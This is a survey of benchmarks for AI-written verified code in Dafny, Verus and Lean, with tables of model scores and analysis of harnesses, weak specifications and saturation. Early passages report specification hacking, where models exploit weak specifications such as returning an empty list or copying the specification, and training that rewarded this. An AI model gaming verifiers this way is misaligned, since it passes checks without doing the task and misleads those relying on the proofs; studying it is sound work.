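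A specification can also give away too much of the program. One BigNum task is to add two numbers stored as lists of binary digits. The specification includes a function that converts such a list to an ordinary integer, and requires the result to represent the sum of the two inputs. In Dafny, this is a *ghost* function, which proofs can use but the running program can't call, so the model has to write the addition itself, including the carrying. In Lean, it is an ordinary function that the program can call. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT master's thesis, reproduces part of Claude Opus 4.7's attempt at a similar Lean task. The model's program converts both inputs to integers, adds them and converts the sum back. This is allowed, but it makes the Lean version a different programming problem from the Dafny one.

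None of these safeguards can detect a weak specification. In one Lean task, the program should sort a list and remove duplicates. The specification requires that the result be in order, and that a value x be in the result exactly when x is in the input and occurs once in the result. A model submitted a program that always returns an empty list. No x is in an empty list or occurs in it once, so both sides of the condition are false for every x and the specification holds. Lean accepted the proof. One ordinary test would have exposed the problem, and a comment in the task file contains an example that the program would fail.

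To find out how common this is, the team inspected five randomly chosen successful answers for each combination of language and source. About 9% had specifications that were too weak, and another 15% had poor translations. Bursuc and colleagues argue that these are still valid vericoding tasks, just not the intended ones. The proofs do hold, but roughly a quarter of the inspected successes don't show that the model could solve the problem as originally described.

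Weak specifications cause even more trouble when a developer trains a model on them. Tan rewarded open models for Dafny programs that passed the verifier, and their success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of the gain came from what Tan calls specification hacking, where a model exploits a weak specification instead of writing the intended program. After Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and let the model revise its answers, training raised the pass rate from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two improvements aren't directly comparable because the datasets and training methods differ, but the smaller one is better evidence of skill at verification.

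### Results by model and language

The headline success rates are 82% for Dafny, 44% for Verus and 27% for Lean. A task counts as solved if at least one of nine models solved it, so no single model reached these rates.

| Model | Dafny | Verus | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 67.5% | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | 30.9% | 17.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
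| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| At least one of the nine | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

The combined figure is useful in practice because a user could send a task to all nine models and keep whichever answer the verifier accepts. But a user choosing one model needs the individual rows.

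Claude Opus 4.1 came first in Dafny, and GPT-5 came first in Verus and Lean. By Wang's rule of thumb, two models near 67% on 2,161 tasks must differ by about 2 points for the gap to be detectable, so Opus 4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 were effectively tied in Dafny. GPT-5's leads of about 6 points in the other two languages are far too large to be due to chance. GPT-5 was therefore a reasonable choice for all three languages in 2025. The cheaper GPT-5 mini matched it in Dafny but solved only about half as many tasks in Verus and a third as many in Lean.

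The best model also depended on the kind of task. In Lean, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 on the tasks derived from APPS, 24.0% to 18.4%, but GPT-5 led on the VerifiedCogen tasks, 34.9% to 10.5%. In Verus, GPT-5 led overall, but Claude Opus 4.1 solved more of the VerifiedCogen tasks, 63.4% to 49.4%.

#### Comparing the three languages

Zhao and colleagues object that the three headline rates aren't comparable, because the tasks and the strength of the specifications vary between languages. For example, about a quarter of the Lean tasks are NumPy functions whose specifications use a format that relies on a new Lean feature, and the nine models together solved only 7.6% of them. Without these tasks, the Lean rate would be about 33% instead of 27%.

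The 172 VerifiedCogen tasks allow a better comparison because they exist in all three languages. At least one model solved 95.9% of them in Dafny, 77.9% in Verus and 44.2% in Lean. The order is the same as in the headline rates, but the gap between Dafny and Verus is about half as large. Even these tasks aren't perfectly matched, because the Dafny and Lean versions are machine translations from Verus.

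Bursuc and colleagues suggest that Lean's low success rate comes mostly from training, since models learn Lean mainly from mathematics rather than software. They attribute part of Verus's difficulty to its two kinds of numbers and to the need to prove that calculations never overflow.

Adding an English description to the Verina tasks did not significantly improve success, and results were slightly worse on average. A formal specification already contains everything the verifier will check. On SWE-bench Pro, by contrast, the written requirements tripled GPT-5's score.

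The team also reran an older Dafny benchmark, DafnyBench, in which the model gets a finished program and only has to add the missing invariants and other hints. The best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% with Claude Opus 4.1. At that pace, the 2025 vericoding results were likely to become outdated quickly.

### Newer models in the old harness

In 2026, Yao reran 423 of the Lean benchmark's tasks: 62 from BigNum, 172 from VerifiedCogen and 189 from Verina. Yao excluded the other sources, mainly because language models had written the specifications in those sources from English or informal Python.

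In the first experiment, ten models ran in the original harness with five attempts per task, no tools and reasoning turned off. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 14.7% and Gemini 3 Flash solved 10.2%; the other models solved fewer. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of the same tasks in 2025, so GPT-5.4 was not detectably better. GPT-5.4 mini solved none, although GPT-5 mini had solved 2.6%.

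These results probably understate the progress. Bursuc and colleagues don't report a reasoning setting, and GPT-5 reasons by default, so the older models may have had an advantage. The older models also had ten attempts on BigNum instead of five.

The harness also reads only the first block of code in a response. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than one block in 53.9% of its responses, often to correct an earlier draft, and the harness ignored those corrections. On the other hand, more than half of Sonnet's output was visible deliberation, which gave it some of the benefit of reasoning even with reasoning turned off, while GPT-5.4 wrote no visible deliberation. Yao concludes that the models' scores aren't strictly comparable.

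### From five attempts to 50 model calls

In the second experiment, Yao replaced the harness with a simple agent loop. Models could now reason before answering, see all their earlier attempts in one continuous conversation, and search mathlib, Lean's main library of theorems. Each request to the model counted as one call, whether the model used it to search or to submit a solution.

With ten calls, every model improved greatly:

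| Model | Original harness, 5 attempts | Agent loop, 10 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 24.6% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.0% | 36.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14.7% | 29.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10.2% | 22.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.9% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.0% | 14.2% |

GPT-5.4 mini went from joint last to second place, 7 points ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. On 423 tasks, a gap of 4 or 5 points is enough to separate two models. An engineer who relied on the original harness would have dismissed GPT-5.4 mini as useless for Lean.

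Extra chances to pass don't explain the improvement, because GPT-5.4 submitted only about 3.5 solutions over ten calls, fewer than the five attempts in the original harness. It also made about 17 library searches (a model can make several in one call). At list prices, and assuming ideal caching, its cost per task rose from about 6 cents to 15. Yao made all three changes at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

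Yao then gave four of the models up to 50 calls per task:

| Model and limit | BigNum | VerifiedCogen | Verina | All 423 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, 10 calls | 19.4% | 75.0% | 60.3% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4, 20 calls | 32.3% | 89.5% | 86.2% | 79.7% |
| GPT-5.4, 30 calls | 67.7% | 94.8% | 92.1% | 89.6% |
| GPT-5.4, 50 calls | 87.1% | 96.5% | 96.3% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5.4 mini, 10 calls | 12.9% | 43.6% | 38.1% | 36.6% |
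| GPT-5.4 mini, 50 calls | 17.7% | 70.9% | 57.1% | 57.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 10 calls | 6.5% | 25.6% | 24.9% | 22.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, 50 calls | 9.7% | 45.9% | 40.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 10 calls | 3.2% | 21.5% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 50 calls | 3.2% | 31.4% | 25.4% | 24.6% |

With 50 calls in the agent loop, the weakest model in this table matched the 24.6% that GPT-5.4 scored in the original harness. A vericoding score therefore means little without a description of the harness and the call limit.

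More calls did little for the weaker models, however. On BigNum, GPT-5.4 went from solving 12 tasks to 54, while GPT-5.4 mini went from 8 to 11 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gained nothing. GPT-5.4's progress was also uneven, with 20 tasks solved after 20 calls and 42 after 30. Yao suggests that the model may have kept extending its first idea for a long time before trying a better one. Another possible reason is that the 62 tasks are variations on only 13 functions, so many may become solvable at about the same point. This similarity also makes the BigNum scores less certain than scores on 62 unrelated tasks would be.

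#### Three ways to spend the same 50 calls

Yao also tested more elaborate harnesses in which a *parent* agent plans the proof and sends *subagents* to attempt it. GPT-5.4 had the same tasks, search tool, reasoning effort and limit of 50 calls as before, so these results isolate the effect of how the harness organises the work.

GPT-5.4 solved 67.8% of the tasks when new subagents started without a record of the earlier subagents' searches, and 88.2% when they could build on that record. Both are below the 95.0% from the simple loop. Subagents without the record spent much of their time looking up theorems again, making 11.5 searches per submission in their first round, compared with 5.3 in the first ten calls of the simple loop.

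On BigNum, the 88.2% version of the more elaborate harness led the simple loop at 10 and 20 calls, perhaps because the parent could switch to a new approach sooner. But each switch interrupted the sustained repair that the hardest proofs needed, and the simple loop finished at 87.1%, compared with 72.6% for the elaborate version.

### Saturation

GPT-5.4 failed only 21 of the 423 tasks, and Yao concludes that recent models have effectively saturated the benchmark. The tasks are now of little use for comparing the strongest models' verification ability. They can still separate weaker models, such as GPT-5.4 mini at 57.0% and Gemini 3 Flash at 38.1%, and they could still be used to measure how many calls or how much money a strong model needs.

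But the conclusion applies only to the part of the benchmark that Yao tested. Nobody has shown that GPT-5.4 can solve the NumPy tasks in Lean, of which nine models together solved 7.6% in 2025, and Yao did not test Dafny or Verus. The 95.0% also isn't directly comparable to the original 27%, which covers more sources and combines the results of nine models.

Weak specifications may also account for some of the 95.0%. Zhao and colleagues mention that Harmonic, a company that develops theorem-proving AI, reported errors in 10% of Verina's specifications, which would be about 19 of the 189. GPT-5.4 failed only seven Verina tasks, so if this copy has the same errors, the model must have satisfied at least a dozen faulty specifications.

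Contamination is possible too. OpenAI gives GPT-5.4's knowledge cutoff as 31 August 2025, just before the vericoding benchmark came out, but Verina had been public since May, and Yao notes that later stages of training could have included the tasks. BigNum is the best evidence against recall as the main explanation, because Bursuc and colleagues wrote it from scratch and GPT-5.4 needed dozens of calls to solve most of it, which would be unexpected if the model had memorized the answers.

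AlgoVeri already offers harder tasks, with algorithms that need longer arguments about whole data structures. The scores of around 40% in Dafny and 10% in Lean left plenty of room for improvement, but they may already be out of date. *Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (2026) describes a system that writes code and proofs together, and reports that it reached its budget limit on only 12 of AlgoVeri's 77 tasks in Dafny. If it solved most of the others, it did far better than GPT-5.3 Codex, which solved 33. Yao recommends building new benchmarks from recent code written by people, which would also test whether a model can work with a project's existing definitions and theorems.

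## CLEVER, VeriBench and VeriSoftBench: specifications and whole repositories

In the vericoding benchmark, the model receives a finished specification. An engineer usually starts with a request in English or with existing code, which someone has to turn into a specification. Lean can't check whether that specification means what its author intended. CLEVER and VeriBench therefore have models write the specification too. VeriSoftBench and FLTEval instead test whether models can prove theorems inside large projects.

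### Two specifications for one function

Task 72 in HumanEval is to write a function that takes a list of integers `q` and a number `w`. It should return true if the list is a palindrome (the same forwards and backwards) and its sum is at most `w`, and false otherwise. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, print two Lean specifications for it, in which `result` is the function's output. The first is short:

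```lean
result ↔ (List.Palindrome q) ∧ (List.sum q ≤ w)
```

The double arrow means "exactly when", so this is a faithful specification. The second is longer:

```lean
(result → (List.Palindrome q)) ∧
(result → (List.sum q ≤ w)) ∧
(¬(List.Palindrome q) → ¬result) ∧
(¬(List.sum q ≤ w) → ¬result)
```

The first two lines allow the result to be true only if the list is a palindrome and its sum is small enough. The last two lines repeat this by requiring the result to be false if either condition fails. No line specifies when the result must be true, so a function that always returns false satisfies all four lines, and Lean will accept a proof that it does.

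Thakur and colleagues preferred the second version for a benchmark because the first gives away the implementation. GPT-4o copied the right-hand side of the first version into its program, and the proof was then trivial. When they rewrote the specification so that a model couldn't copy it, they lost half of its meaning. An engineer may not mind a specification that resembles the program, but if the two are nearly identical, a mistake in the specification will probably be in the program too, and the proof won't reveal it.

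A long list of theorems can also fail to rule out wrong programs. In one task from FVAPPS, which the vericoding team reported separately, a candidate can win each voter by paying them or by waiting until enough others have agreed, and the program must find the minimum cost of winning every vote. The theorems require the answer to be between zero and the sum of all the voters' prices, and exactly zero in some special cases, so a program that always returns 0 satisfies them all.

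### CLEVER: matching a hidden specification

CLEVER adapts 161 of HumanEval's 164 tasks. The model has to complete four steps:

1. Write a Lean specification from the English description.
2. Prove that it is equivalent to a human-written specification, which the model could not see during the first step.
3. Write the program.
4. Prove that the program meets the human-written specification.

Two specifications are equivalent here if every program that satisfies one on all inputs also satisfies the other. For the task of adding two integers x and y, the hidden specification is that result - x - y = 0. A model wrote that result = x + y, and a few lines of algebra proved the two equivalent.

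That was the only task any system completed in 2025. Each system had ten minutes per task. Claude 3.7 with COPRA, an agent that searches for proofs, did best at step 4. It proved 14 programs correct but matched only two specifications, and the addition task was the only one where it did both. In May 2026, the top score on Trishul Lab's *CLEVER Leaderboard* was still 1 out of 161, because no newer models were listed.

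#### What newer agents can do

In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three current agents on all 161 tasks. (An earlier version, *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, covered only Claude.) The agents could search Lean's library and see the checker's errors. Claude and GPT-5.4 had an hour per attempt, and Kimi, which ran on slower hardware, had four.

| Tasks on which the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi K2.5 |
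|---|---|---|---|
| wrote a reasonable specification | 158 | 150 | 140 |
| proved it equivalent to the hidden one | 62 | 60 | 46 |
| proved a program against the hidden one | 104 | 105 | 77 |
| completed all four steps | 55 | 56 | 35 |
| proved a program against its own reasonable specification | 151 | 142 | 118 |

The first four rows cover all 161 tasks, and the last covers the 157 without an unfixable fault. The specifications come from two runs with different prompts. Claude reached 59 on CLEVER's own measure when it could also submit several specifications per task. The increase from 1 to 59 comes from extra time and better tools as well as better models.

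Claude wrote a reasonable specification for almost every task but could match the hidden one on fewer than half, mainly because the hidden specifications are often wrong. Sosso and colleagues found errors in 80 of the 161, and CLEVER's creators accepted all of them. Of these errors, 48 come from the way Lean expresses conditions. For example, task 49 involves a remainder after division by a number p. Its specification requires a correct answer *and* a positive p, which no program can satisfy when p is zero. It should require a correct answer *if* p is positive. Other specifications describe the wrong behaviour, such as decryption instead of encryption for a cipher.

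Another two tasks depend on unsolved mathematics. For example, a program that returns the nth prime Fibonacci number finishes for every n only if infinitely many Fibonacci numbers are prime, which nobody has proved.

Proving programs correct was a poor way to discover these errors. Claude proved 104 programs against the hidden specifications, but 34 of those proofs used a faulty specification, so about a third of its accepted proofs don't establish that the program does what the English description requires. Comparing two independently written specifications revealed most of the faults, so an engineer could have two people, or two models, write a specification separately and then try to prove the versions equivalent.

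#### The trouble with requiring equivalence

Even a correct hidden specification can be only one of several reasonable readings of the description. For example, one task is to return the positive numbers in a list. The hidden specification accepts them in any order, while the agents' versions require the original order. Both are valid, but the agents fail because the two aren't equivalent. Sosso and colleagues found 13 tasks of this kind. For each task where Claude had not yet matched the hidden specification under the more detailed prompt, they had it write specifications for several readings of the description. Only 15 of the 290 specifications were equivalent to the hidden one.

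The test can also pass specifications that it should reject. If no program can satisfy either specification, the two count as equivalent because no program satisfies one but not the other. Claude proved two equivalences of this sort. Requiring a working program for each specification would prevent this.

The last row of the table avoids these problems but rests on weaker evidence. Lean checked the proofs, but the agents themselves judged whether a specification was reasonable, and the researchers inspected those judgements only for Claude. CLEVER's creators confirmed the faults in their own specifications but did not confirm the quality of the agents' specifications. Even so, the result of 151 out of 157 suggests that a strong agent can now specify and verify most short functions. The benchmark also no longer separates the two strongest agents, whose counts differ by one or two on most of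 its measures.

Other work confirms that models can write short verified functions. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 solved 62.1% of a version of CLEVER with loops and changeable variables. The model wrote the program and proof but not the specification, and it had 16 parallel attempts of up to 32 turns each.

Such proofs can still be expensive. *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (2026) compares four systems, all using GPT-5.6-Terra, on a task that needs only a one-line program to return the numbers from 0 to n, separated by spaces. The hard part is proving that splitting the text at the spaces recovers the numbers. The paper's own system cost $2.36, two others cost $8.67 and $10.74, and the fourth cost $5.48 and failed. The example presumably shows the paper's system at its best, but it also shows how much the harness affects the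 price.

### VeriBench: choosing what to prove

An engineer who wants to verify existing software may have no description of it beyond the code. In VeriBench, the agent receives a Python file with a short comment, a working function and some tests. The agent must write a Lean version of the function, decide which theorems would make it trustworthy, and prove them. *VeriBench* (Miranda, Daruru and colleagues, 2026) describes 884 tasks, including textbook algorithms, standard Python functions and 460 on computer security.

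Many of the security tasks come in pairs. Stanford's *VeriBench* launch article gives the example of a function that copies data into a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. The unsafe version copies without checking the length, while the safe version first rejects any source longer than the destination. According to the article, the theorem that matters is that the safe version copies only when the source fits in the destination. A function that returns the source whatever its length fails this theorem, but one that always rejects the source satisfies it. A full specification therefore also has to require copying when the source fits and state what the destination should then contain.

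#### Scoring theorems against a reference

Each task has a reference Lean file, which an AI model drafted and people then revised. The score combines three measures: whether the agent's file compiles, the share of its theorems that it proves, and how closely those theorems match the reference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rates the match from 0 to 10, three times, and the median becomes a number between 0 and 1. The agent's skill score is

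skill = (compiles × proved × match)^(1/3)

With an ordinary average, an agent could make up for meaningless theorems by writing files that always compile. Multiplying the measures prevents this, because a value near zero for any of them sharply lowers the whole score.

| System | Skill | Compiles | Proved | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 0.289 | 100% | 23.7% | 0.102 |
| Claude Code (Sonnet 4.6) | 0.224 | 100% | 11.4% | 0.098 |
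| One reply from Sonnet 4.6, without tools | 0.209 | 31.0% | 28.2% | 0.105 |

These scores come from about 165 reference files, not all 884 tasks. The last two rows use the same model. Letting it work with Lean's error messages raised the share of files that compile from 31% to 100%, but the theorems matched the reference no better, and the share of proved theorems fell. A file that doesn't compile counts as zero in that column, so the single replies that did compile must have contained proofs for about 90% of their theorems. Claude Code left most of its theorems unproved, perhaps because it attempted more of them.

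Miranda and colleagues conclude that stating the right theorems is at least as hard for agents as proving them. This seems to contradict the CLEVER results, where agents wrote reasonable specifications for nearly every task. The results differ partly because CLEVER describes in English what to specify, while a VeriBench agent has to infer the important properties from code. But a low match doesn't prove that an agent's theorems are bad, because the agent may have stated a different set of useful theorems. The rival readings in CLEVER raise the same problem.

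The judge's reliability is also uncertain. Miranda and colleagues compared a different model's ratings with those of five people and found a correlation of 0.61, but a rank correlation of only 0.38. They did not run this check on the judge that produced the scores. They also have no results from human experts, so there is no way to tell how a good engineer would score. On average, only 57% of the theorems in the reference files have complete proofs, and an unproved theorem may be false.

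Even a model with a perfect score would have verified only the Lean version of the function. Someone would still have to show that the original Python behaves the same way.

### VeriSoftBench: proofs inside real projects

The functions in CLEVER stand alone, whereas verified software is usually a large collection of interdependent definitions and theorems, many of them specific to the project. *VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) takes 500 theorems from 23 open-source Lean projects, including work on compilers, programming languages and cryptographic protocols. The code and the theorem already exist, and the model writes only the proof. One example comes from a course on compiler verification that defines the execution of a small program in two ways. `cexec` relates the program's starting state directly to its final state, while `red` describes a single step. The theorem states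 that whenever `cexec` takes a program from one state to another, a series of `red` steps does too. A model can't prove this from general knowledge of Lean alone, because `cexec` and `red` are defined within the project.

An average theorem relies on 38 definitions and lemmas from its project, counting indirect dependencies, compared with 3 for a task in Verina. The model gets the preceding definitions in the same file and one of two kinds of context from the rest of the project. The *curated* context contains the material that the human proof used, without the proofs themselves. The *full* context contains every definition and theorem statement in the project, or as many as fit. Each general-purpose model had eight attempts, with up to three repairs after each.

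| Model | Curated context | Full context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41.0% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 31.2% | 23.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 12.6% | 10.8% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (no repairs) | 5.6% | 5.2% |

The gaps between the models are much too large to be due to chance. Goedel-Prover-V2, which specialises in proving mathematical theorems in Lean, did worst, but it was also far smaller than the others and had no outside repair rounds. Finding the relevant material is only part of the difficulty, since Gemini 3 Pro failed 59% of the tasks even when it was given everything the human proof used from other files.

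Long chains of definitions were especially hard. With the curated context, Gemini solved 38.0% of the tasks with chains of one to three links and 21.1% of those with seven or more. Both rates, and the one for chains in between, are below the model's overall 41.0%, so they may come from a different run. The trend is still plausible, because the paper also finds a moderate correlation between longer chains and failure. Project size also mattered, and Gemini solved only 10.9% of the tasks in the two largest projects when given the full context.

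These results probably understate what an engineer could get from a model. The harness removes earlier lemmas from the theorem's file, even though someone working on the project would have them. On a subset of 100 tasks, restoring the statements of those lemmas raised Gemini's score from 41% to 65%. (Aristotle, a proving system from Harmonic, scored 69% under the same conditions, too small a lead to be meaningful.) The general-purpose models also couldn't search the project or run commands. On the vericoding tasks, a simple agent loop with a search tool more than doubled GPT-5.4's score. The models are also about a year old, so the ranking is a poor guide to current ones.

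### FLTEval: pull requests to a mathematical project

FLTEval uses pull requests from a Lean project that is formalising Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Mistral AI, a French AI company, created the benchmark to test its Leanstral models on changes to a working repository instead of competition problems. Mistral AI reports in *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) that its new model completes 28.9% of the tasks on the first attempt and 43.2% within eight attempts.

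Mistral compares the second figure with 39.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, which cost seven times as much to run, but doesn't say how many attempts Opus had. If it had only one, Opus is stronger on a single attempt, and Leanstral reaches a similar success rate for less money. Allowing eight attempts is realistic because Lean checks each one.

FLTEval measures work on mathematics, but the same announcement includes a test on software. Mistral used a program to translate code from 57 Rust repositories into Lean. Leanstral then guessed what each piece of code should do, expressed that as theorems, and tried to prove or disprove them. It found 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to real bugs, including five not previously reported on GitHub. One bug was an overflow when a function added 1 to the largest 64-bit number. In many of the other 36 cases, the model had presumably guessed the intended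 behaviour wrongly. An engineer has to read all 47 to find the 11, but that may be worthwhile for bugs that ordinary tests rarely catch.

### Proofs of millions of lines

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days. Anthropic reports that the proof has 13 million lines, more than five times as many as mathlib, and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher occasionally told the agents what to do next. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1 and wrote about six billion tokens.

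The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me, a platform that maps which theorems depend on which, so that an agent can see what to prove next. It also stores a plain-language description of each theorem, which helps agents find and reuse existing results. VeriSoftBench measures the same kinds of difficulty with tracking dependencies and reusing results, but on a far smaller scale. The success suggests that current models can handle long chains of project-specific definitions, given a suitable harness and a large budget.

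In a smaller experiment that needed far less computing, agents running on three personal Claude subscriptions formalised Vinogradov's three primes theorem in three days, working together only through Prove2Me. The theorem states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. Anthropic thinks other major results are achievable with ordinary subscriptions, given suitable software for coordinating the agents.

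This matters for software because writing proofs has been the most labor-intensive part of verification. Thakur and colleagues note that seL4, a verified operating-system kernel, took more than 20 person-years to develop. If agents can produce tens of thousands of connected theorems in under two weeks, similar projects could require much less labor.

The mathematical projects had two advantages, however. The agents could follow a published proof, whereas a new program comes with no proof, and its specification may be false because the program has a bug. There was also no doubt about what the agents had to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem takes one line to state, and Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched mathlib's. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, the proof contains no unproved placeholders and assumes only Lean's three standard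 axioms. Claude defined many concepts of its own, but a bad definition couldn't have made the result meaningless, because the final statement doesn't use them.

A theorem about software depends much more on such definitions. To prove that a file system never loses data in a crash, you have to define what a disk is, what a crash can do to it and what counts as lost data. If the definition of a crash leaves out half-finished writes, Lean will accept the proof, but the real system may still lose files. A larger team of agents can't fix this by proving more theorems from the same definition.

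Unlike a mathematical theorem, software also keeps changing after someone has verified it, and a change to the code can break any proof that depends on it. CLEVER, VeriBench and VeriSoftBench all use fixed code, so none of them measures how well a model repairs proofs after such a change.

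## Do coding scores predict verification performance?

Someone who needs verified software could use a coding leaderboard in two ways. They could take a high score as a sign that a model can also prove its code correct, or they could use only the ranking and assume that the best coder is also the best prover. If every model is bad at proofs, the first approach fails, but the second can still work because the best coder may be better at proofs than the others.

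### From passing tests to a proof

Verina suits the first question because each of its 189 tasks has both tests and a formal specification. In *VERINA*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025) translated 108 of the tasks from Dafny into Lean and adapted the other 81, which are harder, from students' coursework. One simple task is to remove the element at position k from an array. The specification requires k to be a valid position, the result to be one element shorter, the elements before k to stay where they are, and the later ones to move one place to the left. A test checks a single case, such as removing the element at position 2 (counting from 0) from [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] to get [1, 2, 4, 5].

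In 2025, the best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, wrote code that passed the tests on 61.4% of the tasks but produced a valid proof on only 3.6%, with one attempt at each. After 64 rounds of correcting its proofs from Lean's error messages, it had valid proofs for 22% of the easier tasks and 6% of the harder ones.

Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues, in *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, followed individual programs from the tests to the proof. They used Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.1 on Verina and on 153 tasks from an earlier, smaller version of VeriBench. The model received a specification and wrote a program, with up to three retries if it didn't compile. If the program passed the tests, the same model had 50 attempts to prove that it met the specification. If those failed, the model had another 50 attempts to prove the opposite, that some valid input makes the program break the specification.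 Each program therefore ended in one of five ways:

| Outcome | Verina, Opus 4.6 | Verina, GPT-5.1 | VeriBench, Opus 4.6 | VeriBench, GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does not compile | 19.6% | 23.8% | 20.9% | 37.3% |
| Fails a test | 5.3% | 4.2% | 39.9% | 34.0% |
| Passes the tests, proved correct | 15.3% | 18.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Passes the tests, proved wrong | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Passes the tests, neither proof found | 59.8% | 53.4% | 38.6% | 28.1% |

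On Verina, Opus 4.6 wrote 142 programs that passed the tests and proved 29 of them correct. On VeriBench, each model proved only one program correct. So a model that can write a working function often can't prove it correct under these conditions.

The experiment measures how often a model leaves the user without a machine-checked verdict, so the last row is not a bug rate. Neither model refuted any program that passed the tests, and Amrollahi and colleagues accept that most of the unproved programs are probably correct. They mention an audit in which every program they inspected was correct, but don't describe it. The lack of refutations isn't strong evidence of correctness, because to refute a program the model had to think of a failing input and then prove that it fails. A missing verdict is a failure for someone who has to deliver a proof, but it may not matter to someone who only needs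 a working program.

### What a thousand tests can miss

Amrollahi and colleagues argue that missing proofs matter because tests are only a sample. Suppose a program is wrong on a fraction ε of its possible inputs, and the tests use k inputs drawn independently at random. The chance that the program passes every test is

P(pass) = (1 − ε)^k

If a bug affects one input in 10,000, the chance that 1,000 random tests all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 0.905. A 95% chance of catching it requires about 30,000 tests.

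Test writers try empty lists, zeros and boundary values rather than random inputs. This makes them much better than the formula suggests at catching the bugs they think of, but no better at catching others. One of the paper's examples is the binary search in Java's standard library, which calculated the midpoint of a range as (lo + hi) / 2. On a huge array, the sum exceeds the largest number that Java's integer type can hold. The bug lasted nearly a decade because nobody's tests used a large enough array.

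A proof would have caught that bug only if the formal model of the program used fixed-size integers. Lean's ordinary integers have no upper limit, so the same formula is correct for them and Lean would accept the proof.

Amrollahi and colleagues formalised six bugs from SWE-bench, two each in SymPy, scikit-learn and Astropy, to show that proofs can deal with real software. For each bug, they wrote Lean versions of the relevant code before and after the fix, along with a specification that the fixed version meets and the old one violates. One SymPy function should produce the derangements of a list, the rearrangements that leave no element in its original place. The old code compared each candidate with the sorted list instead of the original, a bug that SymPy's own tests had missed. Given [1, 0], it accepted [1, 0] itself, because both elements differ from the sorted list [0, 1].

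The formalisations are short, with a median of 28 lines, but they are weak evidence that proofs would have found the bugs. The researchers already knew what was wrong when they wrote the specifications, and someone with that knowledge could have written a one-line test for [1, 0]. The derangement specification is also deliberately incomplete, so a function that rejects every candidate satisfies it. The six cases come from about twenty attempts, and the researchers left out some whose assumptions didn't fit the rest of the repository. People wrote the formalisations, so the cases don't show whether a model could.

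### How much of the gap came from the harness

The two models had many attempts at each proof, but each reply could contain at most 4,096 tokens. Both ran at their default reasoning settings. Yao notes that several models of about the same age, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, don't reason before answering by default. The models also couldn't search Lean's library, so they had to supply the names of the theorems they needed from memory.

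Later results suggest that these restrictions account for much of the gap. On the same 189 Verina tasks, GPT-5.4 solved 21.7% in Yao's runs without reasoning or search, and 96.3% with both and up to 50 calls. GPT-5.4 is a different model from GPT-5.1, but only a few months newer.

Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, describe EasyProver, which runs Claude Fable 5 as a group of agents. An agent can hand a lemma or an alternative strategy to others, which start with a clean context and report back only what they found. EasyProver settled all 189 Verina tasks and all 77 AlgoVeri tasks, where settling a task means either proving its statement or proving it false. They don't report how many Verina statements EasyProver proved false. Harmonic's earlier system settled 183 Verina tasks, proving 160 and refuting 23, so EasyProver's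 100% probably includes some faulty tasks. Ganguly and colleagues also didn't run Fable 5 without the extra agents, so it isn't clear how much they helped.

A similar gap appeared on a larger benchmark and closed within five months. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 problems from the contest sites LeetCode and Codeforces, each with a correct Rust program, a Verus specification and a proof. In a single reply per problem, GPT-5.5 wrote working code for 97.5% of the problems, but when given the correct program and specification, it completed the proof for only 13.8%. On a sample of 200 problems, ten rounds of repair using the verifier's messages raised the proof rate to 48.5%, while ten independent attempts reached only 20.5%.

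*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, October 2026) reports proofs for every problem in a slightly earlier version of the benchmark. The paper comes from Asymptotic, a company that verifies Rust code for customers. The verifier translates each program and its specification into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 then wrote the proofs, with no limit on how often it could run Lean. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

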